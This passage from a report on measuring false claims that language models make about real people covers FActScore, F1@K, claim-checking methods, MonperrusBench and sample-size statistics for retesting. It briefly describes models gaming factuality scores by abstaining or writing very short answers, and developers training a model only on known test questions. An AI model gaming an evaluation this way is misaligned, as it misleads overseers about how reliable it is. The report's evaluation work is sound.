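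2. They split each biography into atomic facts, short statements that each contain one piece of information.
3. Human checkers compared each fact with Wikipedia and marked it as supported, not supported or irrelevant.
4. They calculated the share of supported facts in each biography and averaged these shares.

The early 2023 version of ChatGPT declined 14% of the requests and stated about 35 facts in each biography it wrote. It scored 58% overall, with 80% for the most frequently mentioned people and 16% for the least. All three systems made more errors later in a biography than at the start, so a tester who reads only the first few sentences will miss many of them.

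Min and colleagues warned that a model can raise its score by abstaining more often or by stating fewer facts. FAITH, one of the methods in the table above, is an extreme example. It trains a model on short answers, and the average length of the model's biographies fell from 274 words to 3. After removing irrelevant claims, Amatya and colleagues found that 37% of the trained model's claims were supported, compared with 28% for the original model, so the much shorter biographies scored higher.

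Later tests correct for this by also measuring how much a biography covers. If a biography makes T claims, of which S are supported, and a reasonable one would contain K supported claims, then

precision = S / T

recall = S / K, up to a maximum of 1

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

When K is 20, a biography with one true claim has a precision of 100% but a recall of 5%, so its F1@K is about 10%. A biography with 18 true claims and 6 false ones has a precision of 75%, a recall of 90% and an F1@K of 82%. On this measure, FAITH scored 4% and the original model 33%.

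F1@K is useful for comparing models as sources of information, but it is a poor way to check that false claims have stopped. It scores the biography with six false claims much higher than the short one with none, which the person described might well prefer. Like PersonQA's hallucination rate, FActScore and F1@K give every false claim the same weight, however damaging it is. A tester should report the number of false claims per biography and list the damaging ones individually.

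Even a low error rate per claim can leave many biographies with an error. In OpenAI's 2025 tests of five models with web browsing, average error rates ranged from 0.6% to 5.7%, depending on the model and the set of questions. If each claim has a 1% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, 26% of biographies with 30 claims will contain at least one error. At 5%, the figure is 79%.

Current methods differ mainly in how they split the text. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) compares three of them. Suppose a model writes, "Orla Venderby was convicted of fraud in Haskmoor in 2015."

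- **RefChecker** breaks the sentence into separate statements, each with a subject, a relation and an object.
- **VeriScore** keeps it as one claim, because the place and year help a checker find the right evidence.
- **TriQua** treats the conviction as the core fact and attaches the place and year as qualifiers, each of which counts separately.

When only the year is wrong, VeriScore rejects the whole claim, while TriQua gives it two points out of three. Partial credit makes sense for a slightly wrong date, but it can hide a serious error. If Venderby stood trial in Haskmoor in 2015 and the court acquitted her, a checker might mark only the word "convicted" as wrong, and the false claim that she was convicted would still get two points out of three.

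Liu and colleagues compared the methods with human judgements of 157 ChatGPT biographies. TriQua's scores differed from the human ones by about 8 percentage points on average, and VeriScore's by about 9. The methods can therefore separate good models from bad ones, but they are far too imprecise to show that a model has stopped making a rare false claim.

Checking the claims is harder than splitting the text into them. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers examined 410 claims that a model had extracted from longer answers. Only one misstated the original text, and another 13 were unclear on their own, for instance because they used "he" instead of a name. But splitting isn't fully repeatable. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same responses, it produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of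 the responses.

Two members of the same team also checked 300 of VeriScore's verdicts by hand. Where both agreed on the answer, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. Many of the rejected claims were true, but the search had not found support for them. Precision also depends on the evidence, and fell by about 20 percentage points when the researchers checked biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results.

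These people had Wikipedia articles. An automated checker would do worse with Quillane. It could find no page about her and reject a correct statement about where she works, just as it would reject an invented conviction. Her own answers are the only practical way to tell the true statement from the false one.

### One person, 33 models

In *MonperrusBench* (2026), Martin Monperrus, a software researcher at KTH in Stockholm, tested what models say about him. He knows of nobody else with his name. Between April 2025 and February 2026, he sent many models the prompt "biography of Martin Monperrus" and counted the false claims in each reply. He used the developers' programming interfaces rather than their chatbots and turned off random variation where possible.

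| False claims | Models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | GPT-5, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| 1–2 | 6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1, GPT-4o |
| 4–5 | 7 | Gemini 3 Pro, Grok-3, GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| 7–9 | 6 | GPT-4, Kimi K2, Grok-4 |
| 10 or more | 1 | gpt-oss-20b |

Most of the errors were plausible for a computer scientist. Models listed the wrong universities, doctoral supervisor and dissertation topic, and credited him with software written by others and prizes he had never won. Two models got his year of birth wrong, and Grok-4 wrongly listed photography as one of his interests.

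The test has a big advantage over web-based checking, because Monperrus can recognize a false claim that no public source contradicts. It also shows that a model can write about a little-known person without inventing anything. But counting false claims rewards short answers. The shortest reply, from GPT-5 nano, had no errors, while the longest, from gpt-oss-20b, was about eight times as long and had the most errors. Monperrus doesn't report how many true claims each reply contained, so some of the 13 models with no errors may have written very little.

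He considers himself representative of average individuals, but a researcher with many publications leaves far more text online than a bookkeeper. He also used only one prompt, so a model whose answers to it contained no false claims might produce several if he asked about his employer or awards.

The report is also inconsistent in places. Its text refers to 29 models, but the full table lists 33, and another model, Qwen3 235B, appears only in the text. GPT-4 has eight false claims in the text and seven in the table. The abstract includes the "gpt-5 family" among the models without errors, yet GPT-5.1 made two. The table also gives little support for Monperrus's suggestion that smaller models may invent details more often. GPT-4o mini made no errors and GPT-4o made two, while the very small Gemma 3 1B made two and Grok-4 made nine. The main finding that models varied widely still holds, but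 these discrepancies are a reason not to rely on small differences in the ranking.

Monperrus then tested whether other models could do the checking. He gave each biography to five of them, with a list of the false claims he had found across all the models, and asked which of those claims appeared in the biography. In the table, precision is the share of the judging model's reports that were correct, and recall is the share of the false claims in the biographies that it found.

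| Judge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 25% | 34% | 0.29 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61% | 57% | 0.59 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65% | 88% | 0.74 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 72% | 92% | 0.81 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 88% | 0.93 |

Gemini 3 Pro had the best overall score, but it still missed about one false claim in eight. A tester who will review every report by hand might prefer Claude Opus 4.5, which found slightly more of the errors but also raised more false alarms. Either model could help check whether a known accusation against Venderby has returned, but the results don't show that a model can spot a new one, because the judges only had to match the text against a list.

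### How many clean answers are enough?

If a model makes a false claim with probability p each time, the chance that n independent answers are all clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, we set this chance to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a model gives 300 answers with no false claims, its true rate of false claims could be anywhere from zero to about 1%. A 1% rate would mean about 100 false claims if 10,000 people asked the model the question. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 answers with no false claims.

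The answers must also be independent. If a tester turns off random variation and repeats the same prompt 300 times, most of the replies will be nearly identical and the test will provide little more information than a single reply would.

Even 300 properly varied answers about one person reveal very little about anyone else. The table compares three ways to use 300 questions, assuming that all the answers are clean and the tester chose the people at random.

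| People × questions each | Lowest rate of false claims the test would probably catch for an affected person | Share of people who could still be affected at that rate or a higher one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 300 | 1% | Up to about 95% |
| 30 × 10 | 26% | Up to about 10% |
| 300 × 1 | 95% | Up to about 1% |

"Probably" here means with 95% probability. The first design suits someone like Venderby, who wants to know whether one accusation has stopped. The last is better for a developer who wants to know how often a model makes false claims about people in general. If it finds no false claims, the average rate across all 300 people is unlikely to exceed 1%. But this design would easily miss a claim that appears in one answer in ten about a particular person. Neither design can do both jobs well with only 300 questions.

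Comparisons between models need similar care, because asking one model more questions does not show how other models behave. Şenol and colleagues collected 42,000 answers from 14 models, but they treated the data as 14 observations when they looked for patterns across models.

To show that a repair worked, a tester also needs to know how often the model made the false claim before the repair. Suppose the old version made it in 5% of its answers. Without any improvement, 100 clean answers in a row would occur only 0.6% of the time, so they are strong evidence that the repair worked. If the old rate was 1%, the same result would occur 37% of the time without any repair. Someone who discovers a false claim should therefore ask the question many times before reporting it, while the old version is still available.

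### Absent or only unspoken?

If a model doesn't state a fact during a test, it may have no record of that fact, or it may have one that the test didn't elicit. This matters most for true private facts, because another question may still reveal them.

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) developed a way to separate the two cases. They asked 13 models ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, sampling eight answers to every question.

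1. To see whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the original passage up to the point where the fact appeared. The model had to complete the sentence or answer a question about it. They counted the fact as stored if more than half of the gradable answers to either task were right.
2. To see whether the model could recall the fact, they asked about it without the passage, in two wordings and in both directions. For example, they might ask where a band played its first concert and also which band first played at that venue. The model had to pass on all four questions.
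3. They also offered multiple-choice versions, to see whether the model could recognize an answer that it had failed to produce.

The strongest models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95–98% of the facts but could not directly recall 26–34% of them. The gap was widest for obscure subjects. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited pages. It recalled 63% of the stored facts from the least-visited pages and 85% of those from the most-visited. When models could reason before answering, they recovered 40–65% of the stored facts they otherwise failed to recall.

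A model that abstains on Quillane's birthday may therefore still have the date stored, and it might recall it in a reasoning mode. The tester should run the questions with reasoning on and off. But the 95–98% figure doesn't apply to private people, whose details appear in far fewer places than facts from Wikipedia.

A right answer in a helpful context can be a guess, so the tester should ask the same questions about other people in the same context. If the model answers more accurately about Quillane than about the others, it has probably stored something about her. The tester should use only facts about volunteers who have consented to this check.

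A model that shows no such advantage may still store the fact. *Inside-Out* (2025) reports strong evidence that models store more facts than they express. For 56% of its questions, all 1,000 answers sampled from the model were wrong, so the researchers had to add the right answer by hand before testing whether the model's internal state favoured it.

A similar check can show whether a repair removed a false accusation or only suppressed it. The tester can give the model several statements about Venderby, including the old accusation, and ask which is most likely to be true. If the model picks the accusation more often for her than for other councillors, some link between her and the crime probably remains. Asking through the programming interface also helps, because a filter in the chatbot may be hiding a claim the model still makes. After a repair such as Whiteout, which replaces a true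 date with a false one, the tester has to look for both dates.

### Testing again after an update

If a test finds no false claims, that result applies only to the model version tested. In Monperrus's test, GPT-5 made no false claims, GPT-5.1 made two and GPT-5.2 made none. Gemini 2.5 Pro made one and its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, made four. Each model gave only one reply, so some of these differences may be due to chance, but they are a good reason not to assume that a newer model will be at least as accurate about a given person.

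An update can bring back a false claim if the developer trains the new model from scratch without repeating the repair, or if new training data includes articles about the original error. Post-training may also make the model more likely to answer. If the chatbot uses search, its answers can change even when the model doesn't, so the tester should regularly repeat the part of the test that uses search.

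Each new round of testing should include the old questions, to allow a direct comparison, and some new ones that the developer has never seen. Without the new ones, a developer could train the model to handle only the known questions, and it could still make the false claim when asked others.

The tester should also be careful about publishing the results, because a later model may learn false claims from answers posted on an open web page. Amatya and colleagues warn that the biographies they released contain false claims about real people.
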